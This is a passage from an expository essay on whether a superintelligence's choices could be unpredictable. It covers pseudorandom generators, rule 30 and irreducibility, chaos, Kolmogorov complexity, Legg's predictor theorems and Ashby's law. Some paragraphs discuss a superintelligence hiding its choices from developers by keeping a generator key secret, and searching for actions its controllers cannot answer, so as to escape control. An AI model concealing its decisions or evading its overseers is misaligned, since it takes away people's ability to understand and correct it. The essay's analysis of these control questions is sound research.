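The same difficulty affects a proof in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) that every universal predictor is "too slow" for certain tasks, including predicting some of its own actions. Of all the programs that make a universal computer produce a given output, at least one is as fast as any other. A predictor that always finished before the computation it was predicting would have to produce that output even faster, which is impossible. The argument is correct, but the fastest program may simply print a stored copy of the output. The proof then establishes only that no predictor can be faster than printing the answer.

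### Defeating a million predictors at once

A different construction makes predictors fail about half the time, on inputs of ordinary size. It uses a standard tool from the mathematics of repeated prediction. An agent chooses between 0 and 1 many times, and N deterministic programs try to predict each choice from the earlier ones. The agent has copies of all N programs. It gives each one a weight, starting at 1, and before every choice it does the following:

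1. Run all N programs to find out what they predict.
2. Add up the weights of those that predict 0, and of those that predict 1.
3. Choose the option with the smaller total.
4. Multiply the weight of each program that was right by a fixed number slightly above 1.

Because the agent always sides with the lighter group, the total weight grows slowly. A program that was right much more than half the time would end up with more weight than the total, which is impossible. With the best choice of multiplier, no program's success rate over T choices can exceed

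1/2 + √(ln N / 2T).

For a million programs and 10,000 choices, this is about 52.6%. An agent somewhat more than a million times as fast as each program could therefore make its choices almost completely unpredictable to all of them. This result covers finite machines, depends on a capability gap and needs no unproven assumptions, so it answers the first two of the four questions better than the time hierarchy theorem does.

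This result still falls well short of the strong claim, because the agent defeats only the predictors that it runs. There are about two million strings of up to 20 bits, so the agent could run every program up to that length, but running every program of up to 1,000 bits would take about 2¹⁰⁰¹ simulations for each choice. It also has no copy of its observers' brains to simulate. And an agent that always does what the fewest predictors expect cannot pursue any other goal, unless both options serve that goal equally well. In that case, an observer can still predict that the agent will achieve the goal.

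### Pseudorandom generators

Cryptographers need unpredictability that holds almost every time, against predictors they have never seen. One of their main tools is the pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that stretches a short random key of n bits into a longer string that looks random. Moraitaki and Pulling (2026) define it precisely in *Lecture 4*, notes on a course that the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser taught at MIT. The definition requires that no efficient test can distinguish the generator's output from a string of coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. An efficient test runs in polynomial time, meaning at most about n^c steps for some constant c. A negligible advantage eventually shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every c.

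Andrew Yao connected this definition to prediction. In his next-bit test, a predictor sees the first i − 1 bits of a generator's output and guesses the next one. The generator passes if no efficient predictor, at any position, guesses correctly with probability more than negligibly above 1/2. By Yao's theorem, a generator that passes this test also passes every other efficient test. According to Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, Yao found the proof after his 1982 paper had appeared and never published it.

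The proof turns any successful test into a predictor. Suppose a test can distinguish the generator's m-bit output from coin tosses with advantage ε. The proof starts with m coin tosses and replaces them with the generator's bits one at a time, from the left. Together the m replacements change the test's behaviour by ε, so at least one changes it by ε/m or more. A predictor can use the difference in the test's behaviour at that position to guess the generator's bit with probability at least 1/2 + ε/m. For example, a test with an advantage of 0.1 on strings of 1,000 bits yields a predictor that is right at least 50.01% of the time at some position. Lynn's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* gives a version with a fixed limit on the predictor's time and a fixed advantage, so the idea also makes sense for real machines with keys of a fixed length.

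Passing as random in everyday use is much easier. Lynn's example is a generator that repeatedly multiplies a secret number by a constant, adds another constant, takes the remainder after dividing by a prime p, and outputs the last binary digit. Its output counts as random under the traditional definition, but someone who has seen about as many output bits as p has binary digits can efficiently recover the secret number and predict every later bit. People are even worse at producing random sequences. Aaronson wrote a program that invited users to press the keys G and H in any order. The program looked only at which key had usually followed the same recent sequence, and it regularly predicted about 70% of their choices.

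### The assumption behind them

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute, but every efficient method of inverting it has only a negligible chance of success on a random input. One candidate adds up some of the numbers in a list. It is easy to check that 14, 23 and 67 add up to 104, but finding which numbers in the list 14, 23, 38, 51 and 67 have that sum takes a search. A list of 200 numbers has 2²⁰⁰ subsets.

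Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali showed how to turn certain one-way functions into generators. Their method starts from the key, applies a one-way function f repeatedly, and reveals one chosen bit of each result. If the generator outputs these bits in reverse order, predicting the next one means working out the chosen bit of a number x from f(x), which is provably hard. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby later proved that any one-way function is enough, although their construction is much more complicated.

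If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, which means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The converse may not hold, because P ≠ NP only guarantees hardness in the worst case, while a one-way function must be hard to invert on almost all inputs. Moraitaki and Pulling note that P ≠ NP could be true in a world without one-way functions, which Impagliazzo called "Pessiland".

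A related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, may be false. It states that a standard search problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models had disproved the hypothesis. Even if it is false, one-way functions could still exist, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be far too slow to count as efficient. A proof that P = NP would rule them out. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) treated whether P = NP as an open question in late November, while reporting rumours that AI models had made mathematical discoveries too dangerous to publish. The time hierarchy theorem, by contrast, would remain true even if P = NP.

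### A weak device with a secret

If one-way functions exist, the output of a pseudorandom generator is unpredictable to every efficient algorithm, including any that only a superintelligence could discover. The generator's owner needs only a cheap chip to run it, and cryptographers assume that the adversary knows everything about the design except the key.

Suppose the key has 128 bits and the best attack is to try every possible key. A predictor that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to finish. A predictor a million times faster would need 11 million years, and the chip's owner could cancel that improvement by adding 20 bits to the key, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A person with a phone could therefore make choices that a superintelligence would predict no better than chance, unless it obtained her key.

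The advantage comes from the secret key, so the result does not need the capability gap that the strong claim requires. The key protects an agent equally well whether the predictor is weaker or stronger than the agent. The limit is on computing time because a predictor with unlimited time could always find the key by searching. But anyone who obtains the key can reproduce the output as fast as the generator does. A superintelligence could therefore use a generator to hide its choices from its developers only if it could also hide the key from them. Developers who can read its memory and know where to look for the key can run the generator themselves.

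Keys also explain how a simple device can be hard to predict. Lloyd's simplest example of a man-made decider is a thermostat, which has only two internal states. He wrote that more capable processors can fully predict it because it is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. This is true if the predictor knows the automaton's rules. But Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed, on cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can learn every finite automaton from examples of its behaviour alone, so an observer who sees only the behaviour may fail to predict a device much simpler than herself.

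As with the other results about exact choices, the outcome may still be easy to predict. If a friend driving a visitor to the airport used a pseudorandom generator to choose between equally good routes, the visitor would be just as sure of arriving. He could also work out why the driver took each turn if he were given the generator's key afterwards.

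## Processes that can only be known by running them

Observers can predict a faster machine only if they have a shortcut, meaning a way to work out its later states without repeating every step. The time hierarchy theorem proves that some computations have no shortcut, but the examples in its proof are artificial. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that ordinary processes in nature and in computers usually have no shortcut either. If he is right, people might be unable to predict a superintelligence's decisions in time, even with a copy of its program.

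### Two rules that differ in one entry

Wolfram's best-known examples are elementary cellular automata. Each one is a row of cells, with a 0 or a 1 in every cell, that changes in steps. A fixed rule determines a cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. In rule 30, a cell's new value is

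left XOR (centre OR right),

where OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is.

The first row is a single 1 surrounded by 0s. The cell to the left of the 1 has the neighbourhood 0, 0, 1, so it becomes 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1. The middle cell has 0, 1, 0 and stays 1, and the cell to the right has 1, 0, 0 and becomes 1. The next row is 111. One step later, the middle cell has 1, 1, 1 and becomes 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0, and the row is 11001.

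| Row | Rule 30 | Rule 158 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 11001 | 11101 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1110011 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 111011101 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 11100110011 |

Rule 158 differs from rule 30 only in that three 1s produce a 1 instead of a 0. But its rows follow a formula, which Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) give in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. If n is even, row n is n/2 copies of 1110 followed by a 1. If n is odd, it is 111 followed by (n − 1)/2 copies of 0011. So row 1,000,000 is 500,000 copies of 1110 followed by a 1.

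Nobody has found a formula like this for rule 30. Row k has 2k + 1 cells, so running the rule to row n takes about n² cell updates, or a trillion for row 1,000,000.

### Wolfram's conjecture

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict it "except by going through almost as many steps of computation" as the process itself. He inferred that systems whose behaviour looks complex to people can almost never have a simple theory.

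Wolfram based this conjecture on computer experiments and did not prove it. In the book's text on the Wolfram Science website, he describes many of his systems as "no doubt" irreducible. A complex appearance is weak evidence of irreducibility. Rule 90, in which a cell's new value is the XOR of its two neighbours, produces an intricate pattern of nested triangles from a single 1. Yet each cell's value depends only on whether a particular entry in Pascal's triangle is odd or even, which can be calculated quickly without running the rule.

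Rule 30 itself remains unsolved. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered money for answers to three questions about its centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The questions, as reported in Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces 30000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*, are whether the column never becomes periodic, whether 0s and 1s are equally common in it on average, and whether computing its nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. Simulating the rule as far as the nth cell takes about n² updates, so even if the answer to the last question is yes, a much faster method could still exist.

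Recent progress has been modest. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of 1s, no column ever settles permanently on 0 or on 1. A column could still end up alternating between 0 and 1. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some small shortcuts by showing that any finite automaton that produces the centre column by reading the binary digits of the row number, lowest digit first, needs at least 8,191 states. A larger automaton, or a different kind of program, might still provide a shortcut.

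### Making the idea exact

Zwirn and Delahaye tried to define irreducibility mathematically. No automaton satisfies the obvious definition, which is that the only way to reach row n is to pass through exactly the same rows as the automaton. A program could store every row with its first cell flipped and correct the last row at the end. This would avoid the automaton's own rows without saving any work.

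The final definition of irreducibility allows for programs that nearly copy the automaton's steps. Let T(n) be the time the fastest step-by-step simulation needs to reach row n. A program follows approximately the same path as the automaton if, on its way to row n, it writes data r₁, r₂, …, rₙ₋₁ in order, and one fixed procedure can convert each rᵢ into row i. The conversion must take negligible time compared with T(i)/i, the average time per row. An automaton is irreducible if every program that can compute row n for every n follows approximately the same path as the automaton.

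Zwirn and Delahaye proved that if an automaton is irreducible in this sense, no program can be faster than the fastest simulation by more than a constant factor. Any program that computes every row of such an automaton can be turned into a step-by-step simulation by pausing it whenever it writes some rᵢ, converting rᵢ into row i, and then letting it continue. The conversions add only negligible time, so if the original program were much faster than the fastest simulation, the new simulation would be too, which is a contradiction.

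Read literally, the definition is too strict. A program that stored each row of rule 30 with the 0s and 1s swapped would save no work, but recovering row i would require changing all 2i + 1 cells, which is not negligible because the average time per row is also proportional to i. So rule 30 does not meet the definition, whether or not it has a shortcut.

A bigger limitation is that Zwirn and Delahaye did not prove any particular process irreducible. They listed candidates, including rule 30, rule 110, the powers of 2 written in base 10, and the prime numbers. At least two of these have shortcuts. Wolfram had already pointed out that repeated squaring gives the nth power of 2 without computing all the earlier ones. For example, squaring six times and doubling twice turns 2 into 2¹⁰⁰, which would otherwise take 99 doublings. Mathematicians can also find the nth prime without listing the primes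 before it.

### Predicting the large scale of an irreducible system

Even if a process is irreducible, people may not need to know every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), looked for simpler rules that describe only an automaton's large-scale behaviour. This is called coarse-graining. Their method has three steps:

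1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a way to replace each block with a single coarse cell, which throws away some detail.
3. Look for a rule for the coarse cells that always agrees with the original. Running the original for N steps and then coarse-graining must give the same row as coarse-graining first and running the new rule for one step.

For example, rule 146 produces a 1 from 001, 100 and 111, and a 0 from everything else. Its patterns look random, and it may be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of three cells with one coarse cell, which was 1 only if all three were 1. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, in which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 a step earlier.

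Under rule 146, a run of three or more 1s can only come from a run two cells longer in the row before. Long runs therefore lose a cell at each end on every step, and new ones never form. If the longest run in the starting row has 1,001 cells, we can predict without running the automaton that no row from step 500 onwards will contain three consecutive 1s.

The details that coarse-graining discards can still matter at small scales. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld changed one block in a starting row of rule 146. The difference kept spreading through the cells, but the coarse-grained picture did not change.

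Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They could not tell whether they failed on the other 16, including rule 30, because of limited computing power or something deeper. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched for coarse versions among the elementary rules using blocks of up to seven cells, and still found none for those 16. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that larger blocks would eventually work. In their experiments with random automata, the chance of finding a coarse version approached 100% as the scale increased. They suggested that this is because the update table for large blocks is enormous but comes from one small rule, so it contains many regularities.

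Some of these successes are correct but trivial predictions. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation, and Israeli and Goldenfeld count it as irreducible for that reason. Zwirn and Delahaye list its irreducibility as unproven. Universality does not rule out a shortcut from a particular starting row, such as a single 1. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so if a coarse cell is 1 only when the cells it represents form that pattern, the coarse row is all 0s after one step.

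A better example is a universal automaton with 14 possible values per cell, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. They left part of its update table blank. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged, and found a coarse version with four values in which nothing ever changes. The coarse version shows where certain structures will persist forever, although no algorithm can predict everything else the automaton does.

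### From irreducible computation to an unknowable future

A superintelligence's computations may have few shortcuts, because if it knew a faster way to reach the same decision, it would probably use it. If so, observers with slower computers would have to repeat most of its work to predict its decision.

Irreducibility concerns the number of steps, so a fast computer can still run rule 30 well ahead of a slow one. It also applies to every predictor, so if rule 30 is irreducible, a superintelligence would have to work through the rows too. Irreducibility therefore doesn't depend on a capability gap, though it would make a gap in speed matter more.

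The argument that the future is unknowable also assumes that people can't know an outcome without knowing the details. Israeli and Goldenfeld's examples show that this assumption doesn't always hold, and physics depends on being able to predict outcomes without the details. According to *Prediction* (2010), the path of a single molecule in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, and the room contains about 10²⁵ molecules. Yet everyone there can be confident that the air will not gather in one corner during the next hour.

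Irreducibility doesn't rule out forecasting what a superintelligence will bring about, but a forecaster would have to find a suitable coarse description and show that it works. Only some coarse descriptions of a system work, and none of those may cover the outcome people care about. That outcome may depend on a single fine detail, as it does in a program that does harm if and only if some other program halts.

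Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that irreducibility would also prevent understanding. They argue that if the process that led from inanimate matter to life were irreducible, nobody could understand life, because understanding a phenomenon means being able to predict it or at least anticipate it intuitively. That definition is demanding, since anyone can explain each cell of rule 30 after it has run by pointing to the three cells above it. This explanation may not be very satisfying, but many irreducible processes could still have a good explanation at a larger scale.

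### A particle that runs a program

Simple physical systems can also compute, in theory. In *Unpredictability and undecidability in dynamical systems* (1990), the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a system with only three degrees of freedom can do everything a Turing machine can. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) describes one of his examples, a particle moving under forces in three-dimensional space.

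The basic idea is to store the machine's tape in the digits of the system's coordinates. If the symbols to the right of the machine's head are 3, 1, 4 and so on, one coordinate is 0.314…, and another coordinate stores the symbols to the left. When the head moves right, the first coordinate loses its leading digit and the other gains one. These changes are mostly multiplication and division by 10, so a suitable law of motion can carry out the machine's steps.

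*Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) gives a general definition of dynamical systems that can simulate a universal Turing machine. For each starting configuration of the machine, there must be a computable starting point and a computable region such that the machine halts if and only if the system's path from that point enters the region. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the path enters the region.

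Moore contrasted his systems with chaotic ones. A chaotic system "exponentially amplifies ignorance of its initial condition", whereas Moore's systems are unpredictable even to someone who knows the initial condition exactly.

Moore's construction needs unlimited precision. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) notes that a tape of about n cells requires a precision of about 2⁻ⁿ. If a box is one metre wide and we can fix a particle's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, each coordinate can hold only about 33 binary symbols. Like the halting theorem, Moore's theorem therefore does not cover real finite systems.

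### Chaos and the twelfth bounce

Chaos does affect real systems. Suppose you know a system's starting state to within a small error ε, and the error grows exponentially, so that after time t it is about εe^(λt). The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a system with a positive λ is sensitive to small differences. If you can tolerate an error of at most δ, your forecast is useful until εe^(λt) = δ. Taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

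t = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

The horizon grows logarithmically as measurements improve. Making ε a million times smaller adds only about 13.8/λ to it, since ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, worked out an example from pinball. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm, and a ball bounces between them without friction. If the ball's path is off by a small distance b, it hits the disk at a point where the surface is tilted differently, by an angle of at least b/R. The ball's new direction is then off by at least twice that angle. By the time it has crossed the gap, its path is off by at least

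L × 2b/R = (2 × 5/2)b = 5b.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

| Initial error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
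| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

A pinball is heavy enough that quantum mechanics allows its position to be known more precisely than the width of an atom, which AI Impacts treats as the best precision possible even in principle. But each tenfold improvement in precision adds only about 1.4 bounces to the forecast, so the ball's path would still become unpredictable fairly soon.

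A superintelligence faces the same limit. Better cameras would let it forecast a few more bounces than a person could, but more thinking would not help, because the geometry is already simple. Chaos also limits its control, so it couldn't choose a launch that would send the ball to a particular place after 30 bounces. It would have much more control if it could nudge the ball after every bounce, because it would only need to forecast one bounce at a time.

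AI Impacts notes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the board by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it to them. A superintelligence that wanted a particular result would have the same reason to keep events predictable to itself, which might make them easier for others to predict too.

Chaos does not make a computer's own calculations unpredictable. A computer stores exact digits and corrects small physical errors, so someone with a perfect copy of its program and data has no initial error for chaos to amplify. But its inputs can still be chaotic. If a superintelligence's plans depended on next month's weather, neither people nor the superintelligence could forecast those plans in detail.

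### "Dual Computational Horizons"

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines chaos with Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that an agent cannot determine how far ahead it can predict. The agent has a reasoner R and a predictor P. Its prediction horizon is the longest time for which P's error stays below a tolerance δ, whatever state the environment starts in. Ganguly's proposition is that if R is consistent and a computer can list everything R proves, then R cannot compute this horizon for arbitrary deterministic environments with a Lyapunov exponent λ > 0.

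The proof sketch does not support the proposition. A proof from the halting problem would have to turn every program into an environment whose horizon reveals whether the program halts. Ganguly asserts a connection but doesn't provide such a construction. The argument from Gödel is about whether R can prove that P's error stays small at all future times. But Ganguly has already assumed that the error grows at least as fast as Cεe^(λt), for some constant C, so it does not stay small. The same assumption means that the horizon is at most (1/λ) ln(δ/(Cε)), so an agent that knows these constants can calculate an upper limit.

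The proposition is nevertheless true and has a short proof. Take any program, and a chaotic environment that the agent can predict for at least a few steps. Add to the environment's state a whole number n that never changes, and modify the environment's laws so that it immediately jumps far from its usual path if the program halts after exactly n steps. The agent's predictor does not account for this change. If the program never halts, the horizon is the same as before. If it halts, the first prediction fails for one value of n, so the horizon is zero. An algorithm that could compute the horizon in every such environment would therefore solve the halting problem.

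This proof doesn't depend on chaos or on the agent's intelligence. Like Rice's theorem, the result rules out any single method that works in every case, but an agent may still know its horizon in the environment it faces. Weather forecasters estimate theirs by comparing old forecasts with the weather that followed.

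## Predictors that hold less information than the system they predict

A predictor might hold too little information to predict a system, even with unlimited time. For example, if a superintelligence's program contains more information than a human brain can hold, nobody could carry a complete model of it in their head. Several theorems compare the information in a theory, predictor or controller with the information in whatever it describes, predicts or controls. People sometimes cite these theorems to argue that a small mind cannot predict a large one.

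### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string that repeats 01 half a million times has very low complexity, because one line of code prints it. A list of a million coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints it must contain nearly the whole list. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than 10 bits.

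The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, since a program can start with an interpreter for another language. No algorithm can compute K for every string. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) lists this among the limits on any AI, but adds that such limits "do not make every individual instance unsolvable".

Complexity is a poor guide to how hard something is to predict. The first million cells in the centre column of rule 30 look random, but their complexity is low because a few lines of code can print them. A million coin tosses have nearly the highest complexity possible for their length. Nobody can predict each toss, but a prediction that between 498,000 and 502,000 of them will be heads is wrong only about once in 16,000 attempts.

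### Chaitin's theorem

In the mid-1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a limit on how complex a formal theory can prove a string to be. Suppose a theory includes elementary arithmetic, a computer can list its proofs, and its theorems are true. Let K(w) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the string w. Then there is a number c such that the theory never proves K(w) > c for any w, although the inequality holds for infinitely many strings.

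The proof uses a program that goes through the theory's proofs one by one until it finds a proof that some string w has K(w) > c, and then prints w. Suppose the program takes 10,000 bits, plus the digits of c. If c is 20,000, its digits take 15 bits, so the whole program is 10,015 bits long. If it printed a string, that string would have a complexity of at most 10,015, but the theory would have proved that its complexity was above 20,000. So the search never succeeds, and the theory contains no such proof. The argument resembles Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that nobody can name in under a billion words" names that number in twelve words.

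A statement that a theory cannot prove may still be almost certain. If you toss a coin 30,000 times, the probability that the sequence of results has complexity 20,000 or less is below 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁹. The complexity is therefore almost certainly above 20,000, but the theory in this example will never prove it.

Chaitin (1982), in *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, drew a much broader conclusion, that axioms cannot yield a theorem containing more information than they do. In his analogy, "ten pounds of axioms" cannot yield "a twenty-pound theorem". If he were right, it might seem that a mind also cannot predict another mind containing more information than it does.

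Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, argued that this reading confuses a statement's own complexity with the complexity it describes. Simple axioms can prove theorems of any length. For example, the axiom that everything equals itself implies that n = n, even when n is a number with a million random digits. Chaitin's theorem only prevents a theory from proving that particular strings are highly complex.

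Raatikainen also showed that the ceiling depends on how one numbers the possible Turing machines, so it does not measure a theory's strength. With a suitable numbering, it is zero both for a very weak theory of arithmetic and for the standard axioms of set theory. Michiel van Lambalgen had made similar criticisms in 1989. In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Porter (2021) examined a newer strategy for defending Chaitin's interpretation.

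A related theorem about the number Ω connects what a theory can prove to the information in its axioms. Ω is the probability that a program halts if coin tosses determine its bits. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), a theory whose axioms have complexity K can determine at most K + c bits of Ω, for some constant c. A superintelligence would face the same limit unless it adopted more axioms, as Chaitin encouraged human mathematicians to do. But few questions about the future resemble questions about the bits of Ω.

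### Legg's theorems about predictors

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) applied similar ideas to prediction. A predictor sees the first bits of an endless sequence generated by a program and guesses the next bit. It then sees the correct bit and guesses again. It has unlimited time and memory. It counts as having learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however many it made before.

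A predictor can be far simpler than a sequence it learns. One that always guesses 0 learns a sequence that starts with a million coin tosses and continues with 0s forever. A slightly longer program can learn any repeating pattern, even one made of a million coin tosses.

A predictor can also fail on a sequence that is only slightly more complex than the predictor. As in the other diagonal arguments, a program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each guess. This program needs only a few more instructions than the predictor.

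Legg's main theorem follows from this. There is a constant c such that, for every n, a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity at least n − c. If the predictor were simpler, the program that contradicts its predictions would generate a sequence of complexity below n, which the predictor is supposed to be able to learn.

Legg described a predictor that comes close to this minimum. It learns all these sequences and has a complexity of about n + 2 log₂ n, which for n = 1,000 is about 1,020 bits plus a constant. In that case, the predictor stores the exact number of programs of up to 1,000 bits that keep producing output forever. It runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits until that many have produced enough bits, then copies the next bit from one that matches the sequence so far. Without the stored number, it would have no way to determine when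 to stop waiting for the other programs.

By the theorem, a 100-bit predictor cannot learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,000, but it may still learn all the ones that anybody cares about. Legg proved that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence, however complex, that some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for the nth bit, for all large enough n. This limit allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps for the 300th bit. A program that generates a sequence this predictor can't learn must reach or exceed the limit again and again, which no physical machine could keep doing.

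The simple predictor is just as impractical. After seeing 100 bits, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. Legg's results therefore suggest that the main obstacle to prediction is time, but they do not show that people can predict real machines. He noted that if complexity includes computing time, the limits apply again, because reversing a guess takes almost no time.

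He also noted that the problem becomes trivial if the machine generating the sequence has limited memory, since its output must eventually repeat. The theorem therefore doesn't cover real finite systems. It also doesn't require a capability gap, since every predictor, including a superintelligence, fails to predict some sequence about as complex as itself.

Legg's last theorem shows that for any suitable formal system there is a number m such that, for every n above m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even when this is true. Such predictors do exist. The argument is close to Chaitin's. If there were such a proof, a short program could search for it and print the predictor, but the predictor would have to be much more complex than that program, which is a contradiction. Legg assumes only that the system is consistent, though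 his argument also needs the system's theorems about predictors to be true. He put m at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and programming language.

He concluded that research on very general predictors, and on agents that learn from rewards, must at some point become mainly experimental. If a superintelligence were such a predictor, its designers might never be able to prove how general it was, but they could still forecast what it would do in a particular situation.

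### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved a limit on control, which he called the law of requisite variety. It concerns a regulator that detects a disturbance and chooses a response. The disturbance and the response together determine an outcome, which the regulator is meant to keep as constant as possible.

For example, suppose a camera has 8 exposure settings and must handle 1,024 levels of light. At any one setting, different levels of light give photographs of different brightness. A setting can therefore produce a given brightness at only one level of light, and all 8 settings together can produce it at no more than 8 levels. So the photographs must have at least 1,024/8 = 128 different brightnesses.

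Ashby measured variety in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. The light has 10 bits of variety and the camera 3, which leaves at least 7 bits of variation in the photographs. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of the disturbance, the response and the outcome, the law is

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

The law assumes that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. If a response can give the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the minimum falls by log₂ k. For example, if each setting gives the same brightness for 128 neighbouring levels of light, the minimum falls by 7 bits to zero. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore states that a popular version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, is not true in general. Its example is a bacterium that can only move more or less randomly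 but still finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment.

*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls Ashby's law "a limited tautology". Ashby might not have objected to "tautology", since he wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment and is about how a table of outcomes can be arranged.

In Ashby's law of requisite variety, the regulator sees each disturbance before it responds, so it already has the information that a perfect forecast would give it. It cannot fully control the outcome because it has too few responses. The law therefore does not imply that anything is unpredictable.

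Yampolskiy cited the law in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) as evidence that people cannot control a superintelligence. He combined it with Roger Conant and Ashby's theorem that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy wrote that people "can't model superintelligent systems" and so cannot control them. But neither the law nor the theorem shows that people can't model a superintelligence. Yampolskiy assumes this, and the assumption is close to the strong claim itself.

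A regulator's model can also leave out much of the system's detail. A thermostat has two responses, on and off, and keeps a room containing trillions of trillions of air molecules at a nearly constant temperature. It is a counterexample to the "law of requisite complexity" in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), which requires a controller to be at least as complex as the system it controls. Ashby himself wrote that the difficulty of regulating a system usually comes from the variety of the disturbances, not from the system's size. That variety is often smaller than it first appears.

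A superintelligence that wanted to escape control might differ from a room, because it could search for actions its controllers had no response to. The controllers could not list all those actions in advance, so they would not know how much variety they needed. This is a good reason to worry about control, but it depends on an assumption about what a superintelligence can find, and Ashby's law does not include that assumption.

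More recent writers have applied the law to supervising AI agents. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reports an argument that a single audit has too little variety to oversee a fleet of agents that choose their own paths. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies the law only to the responses a system would actually choose, not to all the responses it could make. For example, a guard who knows ten ways to stop an intruder but always uses the same one would count as having only one response.

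Ashby also explained how people can exceed their own limits. Suppose someone has to correct the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day for a year by choosing between heating and cooling, which amounts to 36,500 one-bit decisions. If she can build a thermostat with design choices that total 1,000 bits, it will make all the later decisions for her, multiplying her capacity by about 36. The law rules out getting more regulation from the same regulator, but it "does not prohibit supplementation".

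### Large systems with simple behaviour

Suppose an engineer trains a neural network with a trillion parameters to play perfect tic-tac-toe. At 16 bits each, its parameters take up 16 trillion bits. But tic-tac-toe has only 4,520 positions in which a player still has to move, and 4 bits are enough to record a move. If the network always plays the same move in the same position, a table of about 18,000 bits (2.3 kilobytes) is enough to predict every move it will make. Someone without the table who knows the network plays perfectly can still predict that it will never lose.

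Prediction depends on the complexity of a network's behaviour, which can be much lower than the complexity of its parameters. It may be lower still for someone who knows the network's goal and setting. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. For example, a navigation program's route to the airport may take several hundred bits to write down turn by turn, but someone who has the same map needs only the description "the fastest route to the airport".

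*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation much simpler than an AI model must differ from it on some inputs. This follows almost directly from the definition of complexity, because if a short program matched the model on every input, the model's behaviour would count as simple. The paper also proves that explanations covering only some of the model's inputs can be much simpler and still be accurate on those inputs. For example, an explanation of how a system handles loan applications doesn't need to cover how it plays chess.

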